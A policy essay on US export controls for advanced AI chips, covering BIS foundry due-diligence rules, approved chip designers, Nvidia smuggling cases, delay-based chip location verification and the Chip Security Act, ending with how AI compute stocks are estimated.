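In October 2023 BIS told foundries, including TSMC, to be suspicious of any product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that AI chips need. It later conceded that a chip with fewer transistors could still exceed the export thresholds. A customer could also order a die just under the limit and have another company package it into something faster. Foundries often couldn't check the design themselves, because some contracts forbade them to analyse a customer's design file, and the file doesn't always reveal the chip's speed anyway.

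### A presumption and the ways out of it

BIS made these admissions in a rule it published on 16 January 2025, which reversed the burden of proof. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a foundry or packaging company works through the following steps before it ships a chip:

1. It checks how the chip was made. If it is a logic chip from a 16- or 14-nanometre process or anything finer, or has non-planar transistors, the company must presume that it falls under 3A090.a, the stricter control paragraph, and is meant for data centres.
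2. It checks who designed the chip. If the designer is "approved" or "authorized", the presumption falls away, and the designer's own figures for TPP and performance density can decide the classification.
3. If the designer has neither status, it checks who packages the chip. A foundry that does its own packaging outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries can attest that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors, which also removes the presumption. A packaging company on a BIS list of approved packagers can do the same.
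4. If none of this applies, it treats the chip as controlled and follows the licensing rules.

Until the end of 2026, the transistor limit is the same for chips with and without HBM. Chips without HBM then have a higher limit of 35 billion transistors for shipments in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

BIS chose a transistor count that a foundry can calculate without opening the design file. The foundry multiplies the area of each die by the number of transistors that the manufacturing process can fit into a square millimetre, then adds up the dies in the package. TSMC's 7-nanometre process fits roughly 91 million transistors per square millimetre, so a chip reaches 30 billion at about 330 square millimetres, two-fifths the area of the H100's die. A designer can't lower the count by leaving part of the die empty, because the formula includes the transistors that could fit there. The count is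 a poor measure of a chip's actual speed, but it is hard to fake.

The presumption mostly applies when a foundry ships a chip to its designer or a packager. It doesn't apply once the chip is part of a computer or circuit board that BIS classifies separately, so the foundry check happens early and only once.

The US government knows more about approved designers than about authorized ones. A committee of several US agencies reviews an approved designer's export record, ownership and ability to prevent diversion. An authorized designer only has to have its headquarters in Taiwan or in one of two groups of mostly allied countries (A:1 and A:5), have no base or ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, and agree to give the foundry information about itself. BIS meant authorized status to be temporary, so that orders could continue while designers applied for approval.

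Foundries must report to BIS every quarter on the controlled or presumed-controlled chips they make for authorized designers. Each report lists the designer, product names and quantities, and includes a questionnaire about the designer. The questions include whether the designer lacks a website, whether its phone number and address are in different countries, whether its order is too big for a company of its size, and whether a freight forwarder is the final destination. An unresolved "yes" is a warning sign that the foundry must investigate before shipping.

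Foundries don't have to file these reports for approved designers, because BIS reasoned that it had already vetted them. The exemption is sensible if the aim is to catch another case like Sophgo, but it leaves a serious gap for anyone who wants to know how many accelerators the largest AI companies are making.

### The companies on the list

Supplement No. 6 to Part 740 of the export regulations lists the approved designers. The original list had 33 names, including every large cloud company with its own accelerator: Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. It also included Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Cerebras, Apple and Tesla, as well as Broadcom, Marvell and MediaTek, which do design work for other companies. Boeing and the payments company Block were less obvious members.

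OpenAI and Anthropic were not on the list. Neither were Alchip and Global Unichip, two Taiwanese design-services firms, although their location should qualify them as authorized.

The presumption is correct for the big custom accelerators. A recent TPU is a 3A090.a chip, and Google would confirm this if TSMC asked. Approved status couldn't change that classification, so in 2025 it was most useful to designers of phone processors and networking chips, whose products a foundry might otherwise have to treat as AI accelerators. It would also have given controlled chips access to certain licence exceptions under the AI Diffusion Rule, but BIS never enforced that rule.

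### The changes of April and November 2026

Under the January 2025 rule, general authorized status was due to end on 13 April 2026. After that date, a designer would have to apply for approval and would count as authorized for 180 days after applying. A few days before the deadline, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved it to 31 December 2026 in its *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026), to give companies more time to apply and officials more time to process applications. BIS expected the extension to bring 75 more requests for opinions and 20 more approved designers. A company that applies on the last day will be covered until late June 2027, and it is unclear what happens if BIS hasn't decided by then.

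The November 2026 rule, which also restricts foreign data centres, made a designer's status much more important by removing the transistor-count attestations for some designers. According to National Law Review, these are designers that are located, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Russia or other countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, or in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Foundries must check the location and the parent separately, so a Chinese-owned design house in California fails, and so does an American-owned one in Shanghai, unless it is approved or authorized.

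A Chinese-owned designer can't be either, so a licence is its only remaining option for an advanced chip that the foundry must presume is controlled, however slow the chip is. A Singaporean designer can still apply for approval.

The rule also requires a licence to ship a 3A090.a chip to any destination if its designer is neither approved nor authorized. This requirement covers chips that really are AI accelerators, so a designer now needs one of those statuses to have such a chip made at a foreign foundry without a licence. In 2025 BIS could reassure applicants that a refusal would not create any new licence requirement. A refusal now matters far more to a designer of AI chips, because each shipment needs a licence once the designer's temporary authorization runs out.

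According to Holland & Knight, Israel is the notable loser, because a company headquartered there cannot be authorized and faces immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved it. The geographical limit was already in the 2025 rule, but before November, lacking status did a designer less harm. Amazon's chip unit, Annapurna Labs, began as an Israeli start-up but presumably shares Amazon's status as part of an approved American company. An independent Israeli start-up with equally good engineers would have to wait for approval from a committee in Washington.

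The approved packagers may also lose business. South Korean foundries and packaging firms had used the packager attestation to handle orders from designers in third countries quickly, according to *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026). 이 writes that the change is meant to stop Chinese companies from obtaining chips through shell companies abroad.

### What happened to TSMC's customers

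Within days, TSMC told staff to halt affected Chinese orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer had a US licence, according to two unnamed people cited in *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs*, a Reuters report published by The Straits Times. Chinese designers can generally still order chips on 28- and 40-nanometre processes, as long as the chips use neither HBM nor advanced packaging. TSMC said only that it would comply with the new rules as applicable. The Financial Times reported that Samsung had also suspended some shipments.

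A separate source told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers still had access to TSMC's 7-nanometre process until 19 November. Reuters could not verify the arrangements, but if the source is right, Chinese AI companies were still using the attestations almost two years after the Sophgo case. TSMC now also looks into customers' major shareholders, packagers and shipping routes, including for orders from subsidiaries in Taiwan, the United States, Europe and Japan. These checks address the Sophgo problem more directly than a transistor count does, because they concern who is behind an order.

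The rule also affected chips that have nothing to do with AI. Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, relays a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC had paused shipments, and The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) adds that these included orders from non-Chinese designers. Nikkei's source expected delays for phone processors and self-driving chips and trouble for start-ups across Asia. The 16-nanometre threshold dates from January 2025, though some coverage treated it as new. Under the new rule, many designers lost the easy way of showing that a chip is harmless. Xiaomi's 2025 phone processor, for instance, has about 19 billion transistors, so TSMC could have cleared it by attesting to the count. After November it would need a licence as a presumed data-centre chip.

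The changes presumably helped Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, if they had any effect. These companies are approved, and stricter rules for everyone else leave them more of TSMC's capacity.

### OpenAI's architecture, Broadcom's layout

OpenAI's position is harder to work out, because it shared the design work on its Jalapeño chip with Broadcom. The January 2025 rule added five definitions to the regulations, including ones for foundries and packagers, but none for "designer". The law firms' accounts of the November rule don't mention one either.

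Either OpenAI or Broadcom could reasonably be considered the designer. A chip's TPP depends largely on its architecture, which is OpenAI's work. Performance density also depends on the area of the silicon, which is settled only when Broadcom lays out the chip. An attestation needs both figures, and both companies presumably know them by the time TSMC starts production, so the practical question is whose signature and status count.

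If Broadcom is the designer, Jalapeño is an approved company's product. Broadcom then provides the attestation, TSMC files no quarterly report, and OpenAI need not be named.

If OpenAI is the designer, it is probably authorized because it is American, provided that it has agreed to supply its details and BIS hasn't yet approved it. It would then have until 31 December to apply for approval. TSMC would have to send BIS the questionnaire about OpenAI and report on the chips. However, the quantity in the report is the number of chips that the foundry sold "to the integrated circuit designer". If TSMC sells to Broadcom and Broadcom sells to OpenAI, that number would be zero on a literal reading. BIS surely didn't intend this, but it seems to have written the form for a simpler supply chain.

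The form also has a line for the designer of each chip, separate from the one for the authorized designer the report covers, perhaps because BIS foresaw that the two might differ. A cautious foundry would want both OpenAI and Broadcom to have authorized status, which is a matter of paperwork for an American developer with an approved partner.

Who counts as the designer matters more when the client is Chinese. In June 2024 Reuters reported that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was working with Broadcom on an AI chip that would comply with the export limits and that TSMC would manufacture. If Broadcom counts as the designer, its status removes the presumption and the TPP it states settles the classification. If ByteDance counts as the designer, TSMC needs a licence. Broadcom has too much to lose to lie about a chip's speed, so treating it as the designer might not let a fast chip through. But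 it would let any Chinese company with an approved design partner avoid the restriction that BIS had just tightened. BIS could close this gap by defining the designer as every company that contributed to the architecture or the layout, and the comment period that runs until January 2027 is an obvious time to address it.

Liability is somewhat clearer than status. The licence requirement falls on whoever exports the chip, usually the foundry or the packager, and a contract with the customer cannot remove that duty. The export regulations also forbid anyone to mislead BIS through another company or to cause someone else's violation. If Jalapeño's figures were false, TSMC could be liable for shipping the chips, Broadcom for attesting to the figures and OpenAI for supplying them. No public case seems to divide the blame among an architect, a design-services firm and a foundry. The Sophgo affair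 might have set a partial precedent, but it has had no public outcome.

### How much a handful of factories can do

The usual reply to worries about custom chips is that it doesn't matter how many companies design them, because hardly anyone can make them. Sastry and colleagues gave weight to this concentration in 2024, and Bureau of Industry and Security officials relied on the same idea when they put the reporting duty on foundries, the "smaller set" of companies that could help to verify a much larger number of designers. The main suppliers at each stage are easy to count:

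| Stage | Main suppliers outside China | Chinese alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic dies | TSMC; Samsung and Intel well behind | SMIC |
| Advanced packaging with HBM | TSMC; ASE, Amkor, Samsung and Intel | JCET, Tongfu |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | CXMT, at an early stage |

BIS's original list of approved packagers has 24 companies, but many of them test chips or package simpler ones, and only a few can attach HBM to a large AI die in volume. Only three companies sell HBM in quantity outside China, the largest being SK Hynix. A regulator could in principle compare their deliveries with the foundry's output, so a designer hiding an order would have to deceive companies at both stages.

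So the claim is right that monitoring at the foundry is feasible. Even fifteen custom accelerator programmes would send their orders to the same few foundries, which know how many wafers they processed for each customer. Fabrication is also the only stage at which another company has to record a chip that its owner keeps. So far BIS has asked for quarterly figures only from companies it knows less well. It could get them for Google's and Amazon's chips by ending the reporting exemption for approved designers, which would mean more paperwork for perhaps three foundries.

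The Sophgo case is the main evidence against relying on foundry checks. Although TSMC was about as concentrated a control point as one could want, it apparently made two or three million dies for a company it was forbidden to supply. It knew exactly how many it had made but not where they were going. A foundry count can more easily support oversight of a known customer such as Google than stop a customer that lies about its identity.

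New foundries weaken the argument less than some people suggest. Samsung has Tesla as a customer and OpenAI as a partner, and Intel is looking for outside orders. If both succeed, a regulator will need data from three companies instead of one, all in countries that cooperate with Washington. Rapidus, a Japanese start-up that plans to make 2-nanometre chips, would be a fourth.

A designer that built its own factory, as Elon Musk has talked about doing for Tesla, would be more of a problem. The foundry rule covers companies that manufacture someone else's design, so no outside foundry would check the designer's figures or count its output. It would still need to buy machines and probably memory from others.

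China already has manufacturers that US officials cannot inspect. SMIC makes Huawei's chips without the most advanced lithography machines, which the Dutch government does not allow ASML to sell to China. SMIC also struggles with low yields. The supply of HBM is probably an even tighter limit, since the United States restricted its sale to China in December 2024. These limits keep Chinese output well below TSMC's for now, but they do not let anyone outside China monitor it.

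The November rule may even reduce what outsiders can see. When Chinese designers ordered 7-nanometre chips from TSMC, the foundry knew their die sizes and how many wafers they bought, and US officials could ask for that information. If those designers now move to SMIC, they will get fewer and worse chips, which is what BIS wants, but TSMC will have no records of those chips.

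## Smuggling and location tracking

Most smuggling happens after chips leave the foundry, between the server maker and the data centre. The well-known cases all concern Nvidia's chips.

### How Nvidia's chips reached China

One of the largest smuggling prosecutions involves Super Micro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia GPUs. In March 2026 a grand jury indicted one of its co-founders on charges of diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). Prosecutors said Super Micro sold about $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company in Southeast Asia, which sent many of them on to China. They did not charge Super Micro itself.

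The defendants allegedly set up dummy servers in a warehouse, apparently for inspectors to find, and used hair dryers to remove and reattach labels. The Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* describes these methods and a second case, which the Justice Department announced on 25 March. In the second case, two Americans and a Chinese national allegedly plotted to send China 600 restricted Nvidia chips worth $170 million. That is more than $280,000 per chip, roughly the price of an eight-chip server, so the 600 items were probably servers.

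Megaspeed, a data-centre operator based in Singapore, was a major Nvidia customer. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators that he learned in 2024 of a US investigation into whether Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. Nvidia later found that Megaspeed did not want it to look at some of the chips in its data centres, and put the company on a "no-sell" list in June 2025, according to KIOS's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

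Commerce Department agents spent months on the case until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the Justice Department took it over in late 2025, according to a New York Times account relayed by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The department replied that it had followed proper procedure. On 23 November 2026, Commerce added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Huang testified that Nvidia had found no proof that the company smuggled chips.

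Huang had long denied that Nvidia's chips were being diverted. In Taiwan in 2025 he said there was no evidence of it, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. He acknowledged the diversion to House lawmakers on 1 December 2026 and to the Senate Banking Committee two days later, but maintained that Nvidia had complied with the law. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that he blamed "our customers' customers' customer". This fits the chain in the Super Micro indictment, but it may be a weak defence. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* points out that export law treats wilfully avoiding the facts as knowing them. Investigators will therefore ask how hard Nvidia looked for diversion.

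Nobody knows how many chips have been smuggled. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) cites an estimate by the Center for New American Security, a Washington think tank, that smugglers took about 100,000 controlled GPUs into China in 2024, with a range of tens of thousands to a million depending on the model's assumptions. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) told Transformer that a shell company or distributor in a country such as Malaysia usually imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Shipments vary from a handful of GPUs to as many as 10,000.

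### Would anyone smuggle a TPU?

No comparable case involving TPUs, Trainium chips or other custom accelerators is widely known. The Sophgo affair is the nearest parallel because it concerned AI chips that Nvidia didn't design, but the deception took place at the foundry and didn't involve reselling a finished product.

The lack of known cases is weak evidence that custom chips are safer. Until Google began selling TPUs this year, smugglers had very few custom chips to buy. Prosecutions also lag behind the crimes. The Super Micro indictment concerned orders from 2024 and 2025, so a case about a TPU that went missing this autumn might not reach a court until 2028.

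The best reason to still expect fewer smuggling cases is that a kept or rented chip has no reseller, so the shell companies Grunewald describes cannot buy it. The remaining routes are theft, loss in transit and the disposal of old equipment. A company that has paid for thousands of accelerators and needs all of them would notice a missing rack, though it might be reluctant to report the loss to the government.

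A second reason is that a single TPU board would be hard to use outside its rack, which is designed for one operator, with that operator's cooling and high-speed links between chips. This would deter a market trader in Shenzhen more than a large smuggler, since Grunewald says big shipments can go straight into a data-centre rack. Nvidia's newest systems also come as complete liquid-cooled racks, so this protection is not unique to custom chips.

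Software is the third obstacle. A smuggled H100 runs code that every AI developer already has, which is why buyers will pay a premium for one. Much less code is written for TPUs, but Google and Amazon publish the compilers and libraries that their cloud customers need, so a thief could download much of the software. The firmware updates and the tools that join racks into a cluster are probably harder to get. A well-staffed Chinese laboratory might manage without them, but doing so would take a lot of work for a small number of chips.

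All three obstacles weaken as the chips spread. Google's outside sales create buyers who could resell, and placement with operators such as Oracle puts TPUs in buildings that Google does not run. Google is also working to make TPUs run PyTorch, the framework most AI developers use, which will make TPUs more valuable to anyone who obtains them. Selling directly to a few large customers is only a partial safeguard, because Megaspeed was also a large and well-known customer. The riskiest sales would be to independent operators in Southeast Asia, though such sales in the region's largest markets have needed a BIS licence since November.

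For the next few years, smuggling is mainly a problem of merchant chips. Smuggling of TPUs could also become a problem by about 2028 if their sales grow as Morgan Stanley forecasts.

### How a delay-based location check works

GPS is a poor way to find a chip. The signals often can't get through a data centre's walls, and they are easy to fake. Most proposals instead measure how long a chip takes to answer a message, since no signal travels faster than light. AI Frontiers and Transformer describe much the same procedure:

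1. Someone trustworthy sets up a landmark, a server whose location is known.
2. The landmark sends the chip a message, which should contain a fresh random number so that nobody can prepare the answer in advance, and starts a timer.
3. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the signed reply back.
4. The landmark stops the timer and checks the signature, which shows that this particular chip answered.
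5. The landmark converts the round-trip time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Light travels through glass fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, or 200 kilometres per millisecond. The message has to go out and come back, so each millisecond of round trip allows at most 100 kilometres of distance:

maximum distance in km = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

Suppose an exporter has permission to send a GPU to a data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and the nearest landmark is 50 kilometres away in Singapore. The fastest possible reply from the chip would take half a millisecond, but indirect cables, routers and signing add delay, so the reply actually takes 2 milliseconds. The chip must then be within 200 kilometres of the landmark. It can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds.

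If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 3,000 kilometres. It might be in Shenzhen, or in Johor behind a slow connection, so a slow reply doesn't confirm the chip's location or show that anyone moved it. A second landmark narrows the area, because the chip has to lie inside both circles. Even so, a 2-millisecond reply is consistent with a chip in Johor, Singapore or the nearest Indonesian islands. That hardly matters for detecting smuggling to China, but it would matter for a rule that treated those countries differently.

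Sites close to China need closer landmarks. Hanoi is about 140 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a landmark there would have to receive a chip's reply within 1.4 milliseconds to rule out the chip being in China.

The figure of 100 kilometres per millisecond is also based on ordinary fibre. Radio links and some newer cables carry signals at nearly the speed of light, which raises the figure to 150 kilometres. A cautious regulator would use the higher figure. In the Johor example, this would increase the limit from 200 to 300 kilometres, which still excludes Shenzhen by a wide margin.

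A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but can't speed it up. A delay enlarges the circle in which the chip could be, and AI Frontiers notes that a circle covering much of the globe would itself be suspicious. The more serious attack is to copy the chip's secret key into a small device near the landmark and have the device answer in the chip's place. James Petrie, a specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's key is on the silicon and is difficult to remove. The check therefore depends on protecting that key, which is part of the chip's root of trust.

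Signed replies from GPUs would have helped against the tricks in the Super Micro case. An inspector walking through a warehouse sees boxes and labels, which are easy to fake, but a dummy server has no GPU key and can't sign a reply. Signed replies would not catch a Chinese company renting a chip that never leaves Johor, so BIS needed a separate rule for cloud rental.

### What Nvidia already has

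Researchers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100 using landmarks on Google's cloud service, according to Transformer. This suggests that nobody needs to build a dedicated network. IAPS estimated that such a network would take 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Its researchers thought the firmware update for Nvidia's chips might cost less than a million dollars. These sums are small compared with the price of the chips, but they exclude the staff needed to investigate suspicious results.

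Nvidia announced its own software, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 as an optional tool for customers. A small program on a customer's server collects data on the health, integrity and inventory of the server's GPUs. Fleet Intelligence combines these data with communication delays to estimate where the GPUs are, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

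On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang's Senate testimony, Nvidia made the tool compulsory for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mostly rent out GPUs) outside the United States. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia intends to use the system during BIS inspections and will carry out its own physical inspections after delivery. Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what happens to customers that refuse.

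When Nvidia announced the change, the software covered a little over 100,000 data-centre GPUs, a small part of the total. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly nine times as many Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers alone, though none had yet shipped. The new requirement also leaves out the big American cloud companies, including their foreign data centres.

### What a custom chip would need

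No public demonstration of this kind seems to exist for a TPU or a Trainium chip. One is physically possible, but the chip's designer would have to supply several things that Nvidia already has.

Each chip needs its own secret key, which should be stored in the accelerator itself, and someone has to keep a list of the matching public keys. If a separate security chip on the server signs the reply, the check locates only the server, and a smuggler could remove the accelerators and leave the server in place. The firmware has to sign quickly and by the same route every time, because an unpredictable delay of ten milliseconds adds a thousand kilometres to the radius of the area where the chip could be.

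Nvidia can write this firmware once for all the buyers of a given chip, while Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI would each have to write their own for far fewer foreign sites. But a company that operates its own chips can update them all without persuading any customers. Nvidia needed nearly a year and a political scandal to move from an optional tool to a compulsory one.

The landmarks also need to belong to someone other than the chips' owner. Google's cloud worked well as a landmark for an Nvidia chip, but if Google times the replies of its own TPUs from its own servers, it is checking itself. BIS or a contractor could run the landmarks and hold the list of keys, and the IAPS figures suggest the cost would be modest.

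Even then, the check would miss any TPU that Google left off the list, because a landmark can only locate chips that are on it.

### From the July 2025 draft to the March 2026 text

The Chip Security Act would make such checks a legal requirement. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and a bipartisan group of House members followed with their own version. The May version gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require a "chip security mechanism", the bill's term for any technical or physical means of verifying that an exported chip has not been diverted. A revised draft from July 2025, the House Rules Committee's *Chip Security Act* (2025), extended the deadline to a year.

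The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a further version on 26 March 2026. Bloomberg Law reported a voice vote and Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act* a vote of 42 to 0, so the bill evidently had little opposition there. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the main provisions and criticises them, while disclaiming any legal expertise. The two versions differ mainly in what they demand of the mechanism and in who has to report:

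| Provision | July 2025 draft | March 2026 committee text |
|---|---|---|
| First requirement, due within a year | A mechanism that implements location verification | A mechanism that reliably verifies whether anyone has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern, as far as practicable |
| Reports to BIS | Holders of a licence or other authorization report credible information about a wrong location, a wrong user or tampering | A report whenever the mechanism fails to confirm that nobody has diverted the chip |
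| Stronger mechanisms later | Commerce "shall" require those it finds appropriate | Commerce "may" require them |
| Government record of chips, locations and users | Optional | Optional |

The change to the reporting duty could be the most important one. Under the July draft, a company that never looked for diversion would have had nothing to report. The March text requires a report if the mechanism fails to confirm a chip's location, after a reasonable time for repairs. The July duty also applied only to those who had received a licence or other authorization, so Google, which needs no licence to move TPUs to Belgium, might have had no duty there. The March wording covers "any covered integrated circuit product" and doesn't mention a licence.

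The weaker first requirement makes less difference to a company like Google. Such a company could still move a rack from Belgium to Finland without triggering the mechanism, since neither country is a destination of concern.

Rehman objects to the long deadlines and to the word "periodic". Both versions count periodic on-site audits as a mechanism, but an operator that expects an audit has time to move chips, which is why nuclear inspectors also make visits at random or at short notice. The Super Micro defendants' alleged use of dummy servers supports this criticism. Rehman would also make the government's record of chips compulsory, which would help most with chips that are never sold.

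### Four clauses that matter for custom chips

The July draft contained four clauses with unusual consequences for a company that uses its own chips. Congress has since rewritten the bill but has not published the new text, so the final form of those clauses is not yet clear.

One clause lets a US-headquartered company, or its subsidiary, certify periodically that all its covered chips are accounted for. This counts as a chip security mechanism if the Secretary of Commerce determines that the company verifiably keeps "continuous and sufficiently secure control and operation" of the chips. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta could satisfy the Act this way for their foreign data centres, without any landmarks or new firmware. They could also do this for Nvidia GPUs, so the clause benefits companies that operate chips, regardless of who designed them. Company attestations were still among the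 options in November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report.

For smuggling, the certificate is a reasonable compromise. A large company wants to keep the chips it paid for, and signing a false statement about them would be a big risk. The certificate's weakness is that only the word "verifiably" suggests an outside check. The July draft also didn't require it to state how many chips the company has. Commerce could ask for the number and compare it with the monthly reports BIS now collects for five countries.

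The clause is harder to apply when the chips are in someone else's building. Oracle could certify the TPUs it operates because it is American. A European or Malaysian operator couldn't, so its chips would need an audit, a location check or some other form of verification. If Google placed TPUs in a Malaysian company's building but ran them itself, it could argue that it still controlled and operated them.

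A separate clause in the July draft said that nothing in the Act directed Commerce to require mechanisms for chips that are not "marketed for" AI data centres. The drafters presumably had gaming cards in mind, but they left out the words "designed or", which existing export controls include before "marketed". Read literally, the clause would exempt MTIA, which Meta designs for its own data centres and doesn't market to anyone. Microsoft could make much the same argument for Maia. The argument is weaker for TPUs, which Google now sells. A court might well reject it for all of these chips, but adding "designed or" to the clause would settle the question.

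The third clause exempts companies that only fabricate chips. TSMC would have no duties under the Act, while Intel and Samsung would have them only for chips they also design. News reports tend to describe a duty on "chipmakers", which wrongly suggests that foundries are covered. The exemption makes sense because the designer controls the firmware, but it again raises the question of who designed OpenAI's Jalapeño, which doesn't arise for a merchant chip. Broadcom doesn't fabricate chips, so the exemption wouldn't apply to it, and OpenAI and Broadcom would have to agree on who supplies the mechanism.

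The draft did not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, geofencing (software that disables a chip outside a permitted area) or anything else that might hinder a chip's performance. It also did not require a hardware-based location mechanism, so firmware or software would be enough. The kill-switch clause matters to a customer who buys a TPU and wants to know whether Google, or the US government through Google, could turn it off remotely. It changes little for chips that a developer keeps, since the developer can already turn off its own machines.

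### Where the bill stands

In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add three export-control measures to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported the move and China's objections. By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

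Negotiators now have to agree on a single text. Lau and colleagues report that revised wording from the Chip Security Act and three other chip bills was circulating in November, and that Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both supported adding chip restrictions. The outcome was still open as of 4 December. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, gave at least a couple of the measures up to a 65% chance of passing, according to Marketplace's *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?* (2026). He wants them to pass, so his estimate may be high.

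If the March deadlines remain and the president signs the bill this month, the first requirement would be due by December 2027. Amazon plans to start selling Trainium around then. Stronger mechanisms could take until the end of 2030, because Commerce would have two years to assess them and two more to require them.

### Can it be done, and would anyone still buy the chips?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. In July 2025 it had joined other industry groups in asking the House committee for a technical review before any legislation. Critics of the original 180-day deadline argued that major changes to a chip's architecture take two to three years.

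Supporters reply that Nvidia's chips don't need a new architecture. Petrie, who used to write firmware at Intel, expected the update to be a modest job, and IAPS thought the whole system could take as little as six months. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him much the same in technical discussions, and summarised their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about it. But less than three weeks after Foster's interview, Nvidia made location software compulsory for some of its foreign customers, which suggests that the idea is feasible for the company.

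That doesn't settle the matter for custom chips, because Foster was talking to Nvidia, IAPS estimated the cost of updating Nvidia's firmware, and the demonstration used an Nvidia H100. If some older TPU has its keys in the wrong place, Google may be unable to fix that with an update. The certification clause makes this less pressing, because American companies still operate most of the chips that would be hardest to track.

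The other main objection is about trust. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a slower chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions. Nvidia replied publicly that its chips contain no kill switches or backdoors and that both would be a bad idea. Transformer points out that neither delay-based checks nor the Act requires them. The summons may also have served Beijing's aim of moving Chinese companies to domestic chips. Still, a buyer in a friendlier country could reasonably wonder what else a compulsory update might do. Opponents have compared the proposal to the Clipper Chip of the 1990s, a US government plan for a backdoor into encrypted communications.

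Advocates answer that a landmark reveals a chip's rough location but nothing about the data on it. Some think tracking might even help exports, because Washington could more readily approve sales to risky countries if it could check on the chips afterwards. The July draft also addressed the fear that buyers would turn to Huawei. It required Commerce to assess foreign competitors every year and allowed the department to waive the Act's requirements in some circumstances if those competitors' chips undermined the Act's aims.

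Distrust is a smaller problem for most custom chips than for Nvidia's. A chip that its developer keeps has no foreign buyer, and a company that rents TPUs in Google's cloud already trusts Google with its data and models. The objection applies fully only to TPUs sold for use abroad, and Google has sold few of these so far.

Foster wants to go further next year with a bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU and verification of that licence before the chip could connect to a network. Nvidia could help the government enforce this against a foreign data centre that uses its chips. For TPUs in its own data centres, however, Google would write the firmware that checks the licence, run the network, and lose the use of the chip if the check failed.

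## Counting AI compute when chips are not sold

A location check can find only the chips on its list, and no government or researcher has a full list of Google's or Amazon's chips, so outsiders rely on estimates. Officials use such estimates to compare the United States with China and to decide how many chips an exporter may sell to China. Several laws apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. If governments ever agreed to limit AI development, each would also want to check the others' compute totals.

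AI compute can mean two different quantities. One is the stock of chips a country or company has, usually expressed in H100-equivalents. The other is the number of operations a developer used to train one model. The stock limits what a company could train, but even a perfect count of its chips wouldn't show what it did train.

The most detailed public estimates of the stock are in *AI Chip Sales*, a database from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. To convert a chip into H100-equivalents, Epoch AI divides its peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's. A million of Google's Ironwood TPUs count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Most of the estimates come with a 90% interval whose upper end is about twice the lower end. Epoch AI is most confident in its estimates for Nvidia and least confident in those for Amazon.

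### Nvidia's chips, from Nvidia's revenue

Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing hardware every quarter, separately from networking equipment. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the sales database turns this into a chip count in three steps:

1. It takes the compute revenue, which was $111 billion from February to October 2025, and removes 1–5% for software and cloud services.
2. It divides the rest among chip generations, mostly using what Nvidia's executives told investors.
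3. It divides each generation's revenue by an average price from press reports and analysts. For a GPU in Nvidia's GB200 systems, the price range is $33,000 to $42,000.

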